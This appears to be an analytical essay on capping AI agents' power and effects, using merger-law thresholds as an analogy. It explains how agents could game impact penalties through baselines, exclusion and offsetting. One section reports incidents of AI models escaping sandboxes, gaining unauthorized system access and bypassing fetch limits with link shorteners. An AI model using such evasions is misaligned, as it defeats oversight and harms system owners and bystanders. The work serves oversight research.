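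$$d(s;b)=\sum_x w_x\,f\big(V_x(b)-V_x(s)\big)$$

Here s is the actual state and b is the baseline. Each x is something that counts, such as a person or a goal, V is how good a state is for x, and w is the weight given to x. The function f determines whether gains can cancel losses. An agent can reduce d without protecting anybody if it can change the baseline, the list of things that count, how much gains cancel losses, or V itself.

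A limit on an AI's effects can be gamed if the baseline is what would happen if the AI did nothing. Suppose the scheduling assistant has handled every booking for a year and nobody remembers how to use the old system. If the assistant did nothing today, no one would get a room, so giving the user's colleagues the worst rooms in the building counts as a benefit. Similarly, Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving round a bend would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would crash if the agent did nothing.

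A poor baseline can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty at all. Krakovna and colleagues scored agents from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the ideal. In a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With a relative reachability or AUP penalty measured from the starting state, it scored 0 because it took the dish off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it. In another test, with a vase on the belt, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With a discounted reachability penalty measured against a world where it never acted, it scored 0 because it rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt. These were the best results across eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both failures.

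**Who counts.** In Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power, each person adds to a sum that lowers the score, so leaving anyone out always raises the score. With ξ set to 1, one person with 2 bits of power and another with 0 give a sum of ¼ + 1 and a score of −0.32. Leaving out the weaker person raises the score to 2, while leaving out the stronger one raises it only to 0, so the largest gain comes from overlooking the person who most needs protection. If the night cleaners drop out of an agent's model of a building, measured power jumps although nothing has improved.

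No neutral rule can settle who belongs on the list. Krakovna told AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what people value, a point she credited to fellow researcher Rohin Shah. Turner, by contrast, has said that AUP's neutrality about values was a big part of its appeal to him. Krakovna is surely right about effects constraints, at least, because the formula can't be applied without a list.

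**Offsetting.** If the assistant reduces one colleague's power by 1 bit and increases another's by 1 bit, the total loss is zero when gains cancel losses and 1 bit when f ignores gains. Ignoring gains prevents one person's gain from offsetting another's loss, but Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power still allows the same trade among one person's goals. Relative reachability blocks such trades, but it also means that opening a hundred new options never makes up for closing one, and most useful work closes some.

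If the assistant judges its colleagues' prospects by what they currently ask for, it can raise those prospects by persuading them to ask for less. Alamdari et al.'s formula would have this fault if a designer kept updating its value functions from people's requests, but not if the designer fixed them in advance. Fixing them also has a drawback. If the assistant talks a woman out of wanting a morning room, a measure with a fixed list of goals records no loss, because she could still get one if she tried.

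The woman in the hallway had 2 bits of empowerment when she picked evenly among four doors. If someone convinces her that only one door is worth using, her actual choices carry no information, so empowerment measured from those choices falls to 0. Under the original definition, which assumes the most informative pattern of choices, it is still 2 bits. The version based on actual choices penalizes manipulation and honest advice equally.

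### What happened when the reporting threshold moved

Competition law has decades of data on how well-advised people respond to a published limit. Since 1976, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act has made American firms report large mergers to the authorities and wait before completing them. Before that, firms could merge quickly and leave the government to undo the deal. *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) describes a case in which a gas company bought its only potential rival, and the government's challenge took 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court. A merger below the reporting threshold is still unlawful if it harms competition, but the authorities are much less likely to hear about it.

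In 2001 Congress raised the threshold for reporting mergers from $10–15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that always had to be reported, and within each group compares mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) puts the increase at 324 mergers a year. Over ten years, the change concentrated more than $50 billion of output, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019).

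Stapp accepts that the new threshold led to more mergers but points out that Wollmann didn't show that these mergers harmed anyone. Wollmann also counted two firms as competitors if they shared an industry code, which is often far broader than a real market. Both criticisms are fair. Stapp also suggests that firms may have been responding to lower paperwork costs. This explanation is less convincing, because all small mergers became cheaper, yet almost all of the increase was in mergers between competitors.

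The threshold also affected what researchers could see. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that firms kept the price secret in about 60 percent of some 123,000 deals between 1994 and 2011. After 2001, deals with secret prices grew by nearly 50 percent relative to the rest. Wollmann worked out some of the missing prices by subtracting the prices of known deals from each buyer's reported spending on acquisitions that year. Most were between $10 million and $100 million, so firms would have had to report many of these deals under the old rule. He concluded that earlier studies, including his own, had missed more than half of the output involved.

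### Deals just under the line

Wollmann didn't test whether firms priced deals to fall just below $50 million. Negotiators like round numbers, and he found 293 deals at exactly that price and only a handful at any nearby price. He also noted that the HSR Act forbids firms from manipulating a deal's value to avoid reporting it.

Firms seem to have structured deals to avoid reporting them anyway. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the threshold. The threshold now changes every year, and according to their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021), the cluster moved with it in American deals from 2001 to 2019, which a preference for round numbers wouldn't explain. They also found no cluster in the hotel and property industries, which never have to report.

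The contracts suggest how a deal's price can come out low without anyone writing down a false figure. Deals in the cluster more often included jobs for the seller's managers and payments that depended on later results. The value of such payments is a matter of judgement. After these deals, prices and profit margins rose at the buyers and their competitors. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* reports in its abstract that there were no similar increases after comparable deals that went through review. This comes closer than Wollmann's study to showing that avoiding review harmed customers.

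A threshold can also miss a deal because it counts the wrong thing. Part of the American test depends on the assets in a company's accounts, but accounting rules exclude most knowledge that a company develops itself. According to *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (Kepler, McClure and Stewart, 2024), hundreds of purchases a year, mostly of drug and technology companies, go unreported as a result. A cap that counts an agent's servers but not what the agent has learned has the same fault.

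### Killer acquisitions

In 2013 the drug company Questcor, which had a monopoly on one kind of hormone treatment, bought the American rights to a competing drug and never developed it. To find out how common this is, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, before and after any change of owner. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's business if the buyer already had or was developing a drug that treated the same kind of illness in the same way.

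Before the purchase, overlapping projects progressed much like the others. Afterwards, they were 23.4 percent less likely to continue than projects bought by companies with no overlap. The drop was concentrated among buyers that had few competitors or a long time left on their patents, whose profits a new rival would have reduced most. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were killer acquisitions.

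The study also considered innocent explanations. The result held for companies with only one drug, so buyers weren't just keeping the best of several drugs. Only 22 percent of the inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did produced fewer patents than before, so the buyers don't seem to have bought the companies for their staff.

Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the reporting threshold, but other purchases did not. The table shows what happened to drugs from deals within 5 percent of the threshold on either side.

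| Outcome by 2017 | Deal just below the threshold | Deal just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinued | 94.6% | 83.3% |
| Launched | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Still in development | 3.6% | 7.6% |

There was no significant difference around a made-up threshold with no legal effect. But the samples are small. The percentages are consistent with one launch among 56 drugs below the line and six among 66 above it. The 23.4 percent figure rests on far more data. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that society would be better off without these deals, since the hope of selling to a large company may encourage people to start new drug projects.

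Killer acquisitions, in which a company buys a rival to stop it from developing a competing drug, can escape both kinds of constraint. The buyer's market share doesn't grow, and patients keep every drug they have today. They lose only a drug that might have existed later, so a constraint on effects counts the loss only if its baseline includes that drug. An agent that persuaded a company to drop a half-built competing tool would be hard to catch for the same reasons.

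### Buying the staff and leaving the company

In March 2024 Microsoft paid the AI start-up Inflection $650 million in a deal that included licences to Inflection's technology. Microsoft also hired its key staff, including two of its founders, but didn't buy the company. The AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology firms, says this kind of deal leaves a shell behind.

Regulators disagreed about how to classify the deal. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, reports that Brazil ordered a merger review even though the deal fell below its revenue thresholds, because in substance it resembled an ordinary acquisition. The European Commission invited member states to refer the case but dropped it after losing in court over a different merger. British officials looked past the unusual form and decided that hiring a team could amount to a merger,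 but they cleared the deal because they expected no substantial loss of competition in chatbots or the models behind them.

Nvidia later licensed the technology of Groq, a maker of AI chips, and agreed to hire its key employees, apparently without reporting the deal. In March 2026 two US senators suggested that Nvidia had structured it to avoid review, according to HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026). The deal differs from an acquisition because the licence was not exclusive and Groq could still license its technology to others, but this may matter little if the people who understood the technology have left.

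### Do the law's remedies work for agents?

A designer can count everything used by an agent's copies, its subagents and the contractors it pays against the agent's own budget, just as merger law adds up the shares of firms under common control. The equivalent for AUP would be to measure what the agent and everything working for it could achieve, and compare that with what the agent could achieve before the others existed. This would answer much of Armstrong's objection, because a later pause would no longer reset the comparison.

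It is hard to decide what the agent controls. Wollmann and two co-authors describe private equity's way around the legal definition of control as an antitrust loophole. British officials found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but not control, and acknowledged that there is no clear line between the two. A subagent running on the agent's own account leaves a record that is easy to trace, but an independent agent that has merely learned to cooperate does not. The designer could test for control by changing the first agent's requests in a simulation and checking whether the second agent's behaviour changes, but would have to know which agents to test.

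Another remedy is to judge a deal by its substance. An American rule, 801.90, lets authorities disregard a structure that firms adopted to avoid reporting. An agent's overseer could similarly ask what an arrangement achieves, whatever the agent calls it. But someone outside the agent has to make that judgement, because a fixed formula only applies the definition it already contains. Vaithyanathan warns that a standard broad enough to catch scattered influence would also catch ordinary investment. An overseer would likewise stop some harmless work. The cluster of deals below the threshold suggests that a ban on avoidance does little if few people check.

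Authorities can also examine deals below the reporting threshold. In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to disclose a decade of acquisitions, and learned of more than 1,000 unreported ones. According to Wollmann, the companies would have had to report many of them if the threshold had counted debt, deferred pay and payments tied to later milestones. A spending cap on an AI agent should likewise count what the agent has promised to pay as well as what it has paid.

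Random checks of small actions are much easier to run on an agent than on a company, since software can record every purchase and login that passes through the designer's systems. Acting on what the checks find may be harder. Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, and Frazier suggest approving some AI mergers on condition that the buyer sells the business again if the market later becomes too concentrated. A designer can take back rented servers on similar terms, but it can't easily take back what an agent learned from a confidential file.

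The test that Kepler, Naiker and Stewart used would work almost unchanged on an AI agent with a spending cap. A designer could run the agent many times with a cap of $100, then with a cap of $130, and see whether a cluster of purchases moves from just under $100 to just under $130. An agent with $100 to spend has good reason to plan for $99, so a moving cluster wouldn't prove that anything was wrong. The designer would also have to look at what the agent left out of the price and what it did with the things it bought.

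## What can be measured in today's AI agents

A company that runs a language-model agent can change the agent's spending cap and see where its purchases cluster. This requires only a list of purchases, which the company usually has. The agent acts by calling tools, such as a web browser, a payment service or a program that runs code, so the company can see from a log of the calls what the agent has used. It is harder to see what the agent could do, or what other people have lost.

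### Permissions, credentials, compute and spending

Bills and access logs give exact figures, but most of these figures measure an agent's activity rather than its power. Suppose an agent has permission to use 40 of its company's systems and used six of them last month. Forty is the better measure of its power, because the agent could open the other 34 at any time. Now suppose one of the six contains an old file with an administrator's password that works on 200 more. The agent can reach 240 systems, but its permissions list only 40. The company could probably find this password by searching everything the agent has read, but that search would miss a password the agent could get by asking a colleague.

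Even a list of permissions can be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the open internet.

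Anthropic found these three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A record of the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so a complete log is of little use until someone knows what to look for. The rate of four in 481 million also doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves when it has the chance, because only about 2 percent of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access.

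Other tests went wrong in 2026. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment. They then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

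Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the Claude incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault in the models involves wanting power for its own sake, which fits Turner's view that agents gain power because it helps with other goals. But these were tests of hacking, and the Claude models ran without the safeguards that released models have, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent would do the same in a task such as booking rooms.

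Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases, some of them from the company's own daily use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The shortened links are the most instructive case for an own-power limit, because a log can include every request and still show nothing that looks like a breach.

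### Estimating influence from transcripts

A search for known warning signs will miss unfamiliar ones. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner propose a more general signal in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They estimate how much each action changes what happens later in a run, without listing important actions in advance. For an action a in state s, and a later state s* chosen at random from the same run, the score is

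$$\log_2\frac{P(s_*\mid s,a)}{P(s_*\mid s)}$$

Averaging this over actions and later states gives the agent's effective empowerment. Suppose an agent on a login page reaches the administrator's panel in 20 percent of all runs, but in 80 percent of the runs where it types a valid password. Reaching the panel after typing a valid password then scores log₂(80/20), or 2 bits. If typing the password made no difference to where the agent ended up, the score would be 0.

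Counting how often each state occurs works badly with text, because two pages can describe the same situation in different words. A method called EELMA converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar lists. It then trains a model to pick the true later observation out of a set of decoys from other runs, once with the agent's action given and once without it. The more the action improves the model's picks, the more influence the action had. In two text games where the right answer is known, counting was typically off by 0.30 and 0.44 bits when the wording varied, while EELMA was off by 0.05 and 0.13 bits. Asking a language model to rate empowerment gave figures 10 to 25 times too high.

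The researchers also tested EELMA on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, using four models that are now old. On three of the four sites, models with higher estimated empowerment also did better at their tasks, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no such relationship, perhaps because reasoning about prices was the hard part. In a simulated airline's customer service, estimated empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74. In a simulated shop it fell with size, because the smaller models invented tool calls and received many different error messages in reply. None of the models could do much in that shop, so the estimate mostly reflected how varied their failures were.

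The test closest to an own-power limit used a shop's administration site with the automatic login removed, so the agent had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. (The estimate can be negative, although true empowerment cannot.) The difference was clear for passwords, but for usernames it could have been chance. The method therefore picked out the moment when the agent gained access, without any built-in information that passwords matter. But the agent needed that access for its task, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can distinguish a necessary login from a suspicious one.

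On the copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5 went to outside websites, mostly the real Reddit, in 43 of 106 runs. This raised its estimated empowerment without helping with its tasks. The increase looks like a fault in a measure of ability but would be useful in a safety monitor, because the model had left the area where it was supposed to work. The researchers think it was confused, but an own-power limit should register the departure whatever the reason.

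EELMA would miss a master key that an agent never uses, because it learns from what agents do, and an agent that behaves the same way with or without the key reaches the same later states. A valid password scored highly because agents went on to use the pages behind it. Access records include unused keys, but they count every key the company knows about equally, whether it opens a supply cupboard or the payroll. A monitor could use the records to find which keys an agent holds and EELMA to estimate which of them matter, at least for keys that other agents have used. Neither would detect an agent that gains power by changing people's minds, a gap the researchers acknowledge for empowerment.

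### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of effects on people, examines that kind of influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

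They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

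Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the study mostly counts conversations in which such a distortion could easily happen. It also counts conversations with signs that one did happen, such as a user regretting a message Claude wrote.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
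| Actions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

Even 0.076 percent of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence agencies were stalking them, called their partners toxic, or wrote their romantic messages word for word. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

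In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to undermine the user's autonomy received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only in conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, and those signs often included regret. A developer who used approval ratings to measure whether an assistant respects people's autonomy would therefore sometimes reward it for undermining that autonomy.

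Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

This is good evidence that some conversations mislead people, but an effects constraint needs a measure of how the AI changes what people are able to do. The study's definition can count a person as disempowered even if she can still do everything she could do before. It would also miss the scheduling assistant's colleagues, who may see their situation accurately and act on their own values but have nowhere to meet. The study also has no baseline for what would have happened without Claude. A man who believes that he is under surveillance might have found someone online to agree with him if Claude had not.

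### An assistant trained to stop at decisions

The main attempt to train language models to empower their users has been in programming. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues take existing code, cut it at a random point, and find the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. They train the assistant to write that much and stop, so that the programmer makes the next real choice.

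They first tested the new assistant on 554 competition problems, with another language model playing the programmer. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average nearly three times as high as with a conventionally trained assistant. Then 18 people tried the new assistant and an untrained one, for 15 minutes each.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% of participants | 22% of participants |
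| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

On these figures, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and about 21 from the untrained one. People preferred the assistant that wrote less of their code, which supports the idea that leaving decisions to the user has some value. However, the study measured how people responded to suggestions, not how much more they could do. In the simulation, the assistant stopped when a continuation was no longer "likely enough", meaning its probability had fallen below about 80 percent. The researchers lowered this limit to about 6 percent for the human study because people in a pilot preferred it.

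User approval rose with empowerment in this study but with disempowerment in Sharma and colleagues' ratings. The difference may lie in how soon people discover a mistake. A programmer sees within minutes that a suggestion was wrong, while someone who sends a breakup message written by a chatbot may not regret it until the conversation is over. If so, user ratings are a reasonable guide to effects on users in programming but a poor one in personal matters. They don't measure effects on bystanders in either case.

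### What developers' rules require

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec both set limits on the agent's own power and its effects on people, but none of these limits is numerical.

Anthropic asks Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorized ways, and not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec barred models from pursuing compute, data, credentials or other resources as goals of their own (OpenAI, 2025). These rules depend on authorization and purpose, whereas AUP depends on the size of the gain. If the protein agent's company had approved the rented servers for the project, any number of them would satisfy both companies' rules, but the credentials for hundreds of systems probably would not.

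The clauses on other people's autonomy are broader. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's choices and support their empowerment by default, partly because this should help keep power in society more balanced. Yang and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that effect, since an assistant that empowers one person can disempower another person nearby.

OpenAI replaced the 2025 edition of its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, which seems to cover the scheduling assistant's bystanders.

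Neither constraint fully covers the danger that an agent will help the people it works for concentrate power. An agent that helped a general plan a coup might gain nothing for itself, and nobody else would have lost anything until the coup began. To address this danger, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ruled out using its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life.

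Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition similar to an earlier one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The scheduling assistant is a difficult case because its user is entitled to book a room and each booking looks harmless.

Written rules also don't show whether a model follows them. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution, and that some specialized Claude models don't fully fit it. The company's reports on unauthorized access are evidence of this mismatch between behaviour and rules.

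### What neither kind of measurement reaches

The assistant's log lists every room it booked, but not the colleague who looked for a room, found none and gave up. The booking system may have recorded her search, but if she stopped looking months ago, there is no search to record. Sharma and colleagues' method would not find her either, because she never talked to the assistant. People outside the conversation appear in their data mainly when they are being discussed, for example when Claude tells a user what their partner is thinking.

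Slow changes are also hard to see. Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, so they could not follow a person who delegates slightly more each month, and each of that person's transcripts might look harmless. They distinguish what they measured from gradual disempowerment, in which AI displaces people from roles in the economy and culture until they have few ways left to influence either.

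None of these studies measures an agent's gain and other people's losses in the same runs. Merger economists could test how well concentration predicts harm because they had both figures for each merger. Nobody can yet say whether the language-model agents that gain the most access also take the most from others. EELMA needs only observations and actions, so in principle a researcher could apply it to the calendars of the assistant's colleagues as well as to the assistant. This would require far more data than one office produces, and the colleagues would have to agree to have their actions recorded all day.

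## Combining a limit on growth with a test of effects

An agent's gains are usually easier to measure than other people's losses, so a designer could use a rough measure of gains to decide when to look closely for losses. The agent may grow freely up to a threshold. An overseer (a person or another system that reviews plans) presumes that any plan that would take the agent past the threshold is harmful, and blocks it unless evidence about its effects rebuts the presumption. American courts use a similar rebuttable presumption when they review mergers.

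Suppose the protein agent may rent up to 50 servers and use the ten systems its project needs. A plan to rent 200 servers would trigger the presumption, but the agent's company could rebut it by showing that the cloud provider has many spare machines. A plan to collect credentials for hundreds of systems would also trigger it, and the company would struggle to show that the plan poses no threat to the people who run those systems. A simple cap would block both plans, while an effects constraint might allow both.

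The threshold should apply to the agent's total growth. Otherwise, the agent could stay under it by renting servers ten at a time. The overseer also needs a second way to start a review, because the scheduling assistant takes rooms from people without growing. A complaint from a colleague could be enough to start one.

### The cost of each mistake

An overseer can wrongly allow a harmful plan, at a cost of H, or wrongly block a harmless one, at a cost of B. If the probability that a plan is harmful is p, allowing it has an expected cost of pH and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Blocking is cheaper when

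$$pH>(1-p)B,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the overseer should block a plan only when it is more likely than not to be harmful. If H is 10 and B is 1, the overseer should block any plan with more than a 1/11 (about 9 percent) chance of being harmful, even one that is 90 percent likely to be harmless.

Irreversible harm lowers the cut-off. Suppose a plan would deprive people of something worth 10 points a year. If the overseer can restore it after a year, H is 10. If nobody can ever restore it, and each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, H is 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100, and the cut-off falls to about 1 percent. Blocking is often easier to undo, since the agent can submit the plan again with better evidence. If a wrong block causes only a short delay and loses 0.1 points, the cut-off falls to about 0.1 percent. But some delays cause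 permanent losses, as when a hospital's agent wants to order a drug before it runs out.

The rule also gives a reason to block the master key that the agent will probably never use. A 1 percent chance of misuse made little difference to Ruth's expected number of bits. But if misuse could shut her out of her work for good, and the designer sets H at 1,000, the cut-off is 0.1 percent, so the agent doesn't get the key. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.1 percent from one of 0.01 percent, though, so the designer may as well use a hard cap when H is that large.

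The cut-off also depends on whose harm is counted. If the company running the agent would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own H is 1 and its cut-off is 50 percent instead of 9 percent. Someone accountable to the bystanders should therefore set the cut-off, or at least the figures used to calculate it. Regulators have not supplied these figures. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework for regulating AI has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

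### How reliable the rebuttal must be

In *The Evolution and Vitality of Merger Presumptions*, the economist Salop (2015) treats a legal presumption as a starting probability that a court updates with evidence. In his main example, 80 of every 100 mergers of a certain kind are harmful, and the evidence at trial is misleading 25 percent of the time. The evidence makes 20 of the harmful mergers look beneficial, along with 15 of the beneficial ones, so 57 percent of the mergers that look beneficial are harmful. A judge who approved those 35 mergers would be wrong more often than right, so the presumption of harm should prevail.

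Salop assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, so evidence that is wrong less than 20 percent of the time can overcome an 80 percent presumption. The evidence must be much more reliable if wrongly allowing a plan is ten times as harmful as wrongly blocking one. The table applies his method to an agent's plans using this ten-to-one ratio, which gives a cut-off of 1/11.

| Share of such plans that are harmful | Chance of harm after favourable evidence that errs 25% of the time | Chance of harm after favourable evidence that errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which favourable evidence is enough |
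|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | 31% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 33% | 14% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 29% |

This suggests setting the threshold on growth at the size where 9 percent of plans are harmful. The overseer should allow smaller plans without asking for evidence. The presumption should apply to plans at or above the threshold, and the overseer should require more reliable evidence as the share of harmful plans rises. Salop gives the same explanation for the sliding scale that American courts use in merger cases.

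Salop thinks a court may do better to ban the conduct outright if no available evidence could be reliable enough. For an agent, this would be a hard cap above the first threshold. He warns that a ban can preserve a mistake. A gambler who has a run of bad luck on the better of two slot machines may never try it again, and so never learn that it was better. Designers who always block large plans would have the same problem, though they could learn something by running the blocked plans in a simulation.

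Useful evidence might include a forecast of each colleague's losses under several assumptions, a simulation, or the colleagues' answers to a question. In a later article, *An Enquiry Meet for the Case*, Salop (2017) suggests that courts should not follow the steps of burden-shifting in a rigid order. An overseer could likewise start with whatever evidence is easiest to get and most likely to settle the matter. For the scheduling assistant, that may mean asking the colleagues. The benefit to the user should not count as rebuttal, because it is already part of B and doesn't make harm to anyone else less likely.

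### Starting with a heavy penalty

Turner proposes starting with a heavy AUP penalty and slowly lowering its weight, λ. This approach relies on the gap described earlier, with catastrophic plans incurring, say, ten times the penalty of reasonable ones, and doesn't require a probability of harm.

Whether a tenfold gap in penalties is enough depends on the rewards. Suppose a reasonable plan earns 1 point and incurs 1 unit of penalty, while a catastrophic plan incurs 10 units. The reasonable plan is better than doing nothing once λ is below 1. If the catastrophic plan earns 5 points, it is better than doing nothing only when λ is below 0.5, so a designer who lowers λ in small steps will see useful work first. If it earns 20 points, the threshold is 2, and the agent will carry out the catastrophic plan before it has done anything useful. The ratio of the penalties must therefore be larger than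 the ratio of the rewards, which is another reason to cap the task reward.

The final AUP formula makes a tenfold gap harder to achieve. TurnTrout notes that the penalty is generally no more than λ. In the order-processing example, renting servers raised the agent's prospects from 10 to 15 and incurred a penalty of 5λ/4.5, or 1.11λ. Suppose that a month later the agent has prospects of 10 and can raise them to 100 by seizing a data centre. Seizing it earns nothing at first and is then worth 0.9 × 100, or 90, while doing nothing is worth 9. The penalty is 90λ/81, again 1.11λ.

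The gain is 18 times as large but the penalty is the same, because the formula divides by what the agent would give up by doing nothing. If the agent could choose between the two plans at the same moment, the penalty for seizing the data centre would be 18 times the penalty for renting. When the chances come at different times, a λ low enough to allow the rental also allows the seizure. A takeover that needed many separate gains would be penalized for each, so Turner's condition is more plausible for slow plans than for sudden ones.

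Lowering λ also relaxes the limit for every plan, whereas rebuttal relaxes it for only one. The two methods could work together if λ stayed high by default and an overseer lowered it for a particular plan after seeing evidence about that plan's effects.

### The European Union's compute presumption

The EU's AI Act already has a rebuttable presumption based on size, although it applies to AI models, not to what agents do with them. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the law as of 27 July 2026. Developers have extra duties if a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. Amendments that summer left this presumption unchanged.

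According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Systemic risk roughly means a risk of large-scale harm to the public or the EU market.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the evidence that could persuade it. The developer must provide this evidence, which should include actual or forecast scores on standard tests. The guidelines also recommend including details such as the model's design, its training data and the tools it is likely to use. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments, and it can reverse a favourable decision if the facts change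 or the developer misled it.

The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk and that its developer must keep managing it, so safeguards do not rebut the presumption. The same principle would suit agents. A promise not to use the credentials should not rebut the presumption against the protein agent, but returning them could, because that would change what the agent can do.

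When a model crosses the threshold, its developer must test it for risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering, but the model isn't blocked. A mistaken classification therefore wastes some testing but doesn't deprive anyone of a useful product. If that waste counts as a loss of 0.1 and a missed danger as a loss of 10, the error-cost rule justifies the duties when the probability of danger is only 1 percent. A designer could copy this arrangement, with closer monitoring at a low threshold and a block at a higher one.

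Lawyers disagree about how much the presumption proves. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the extra duties apply to a model with high-impact capabilities only if it also meets the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. Merger law has a similar dispute over whether size is enough or someone must also show likely harm.

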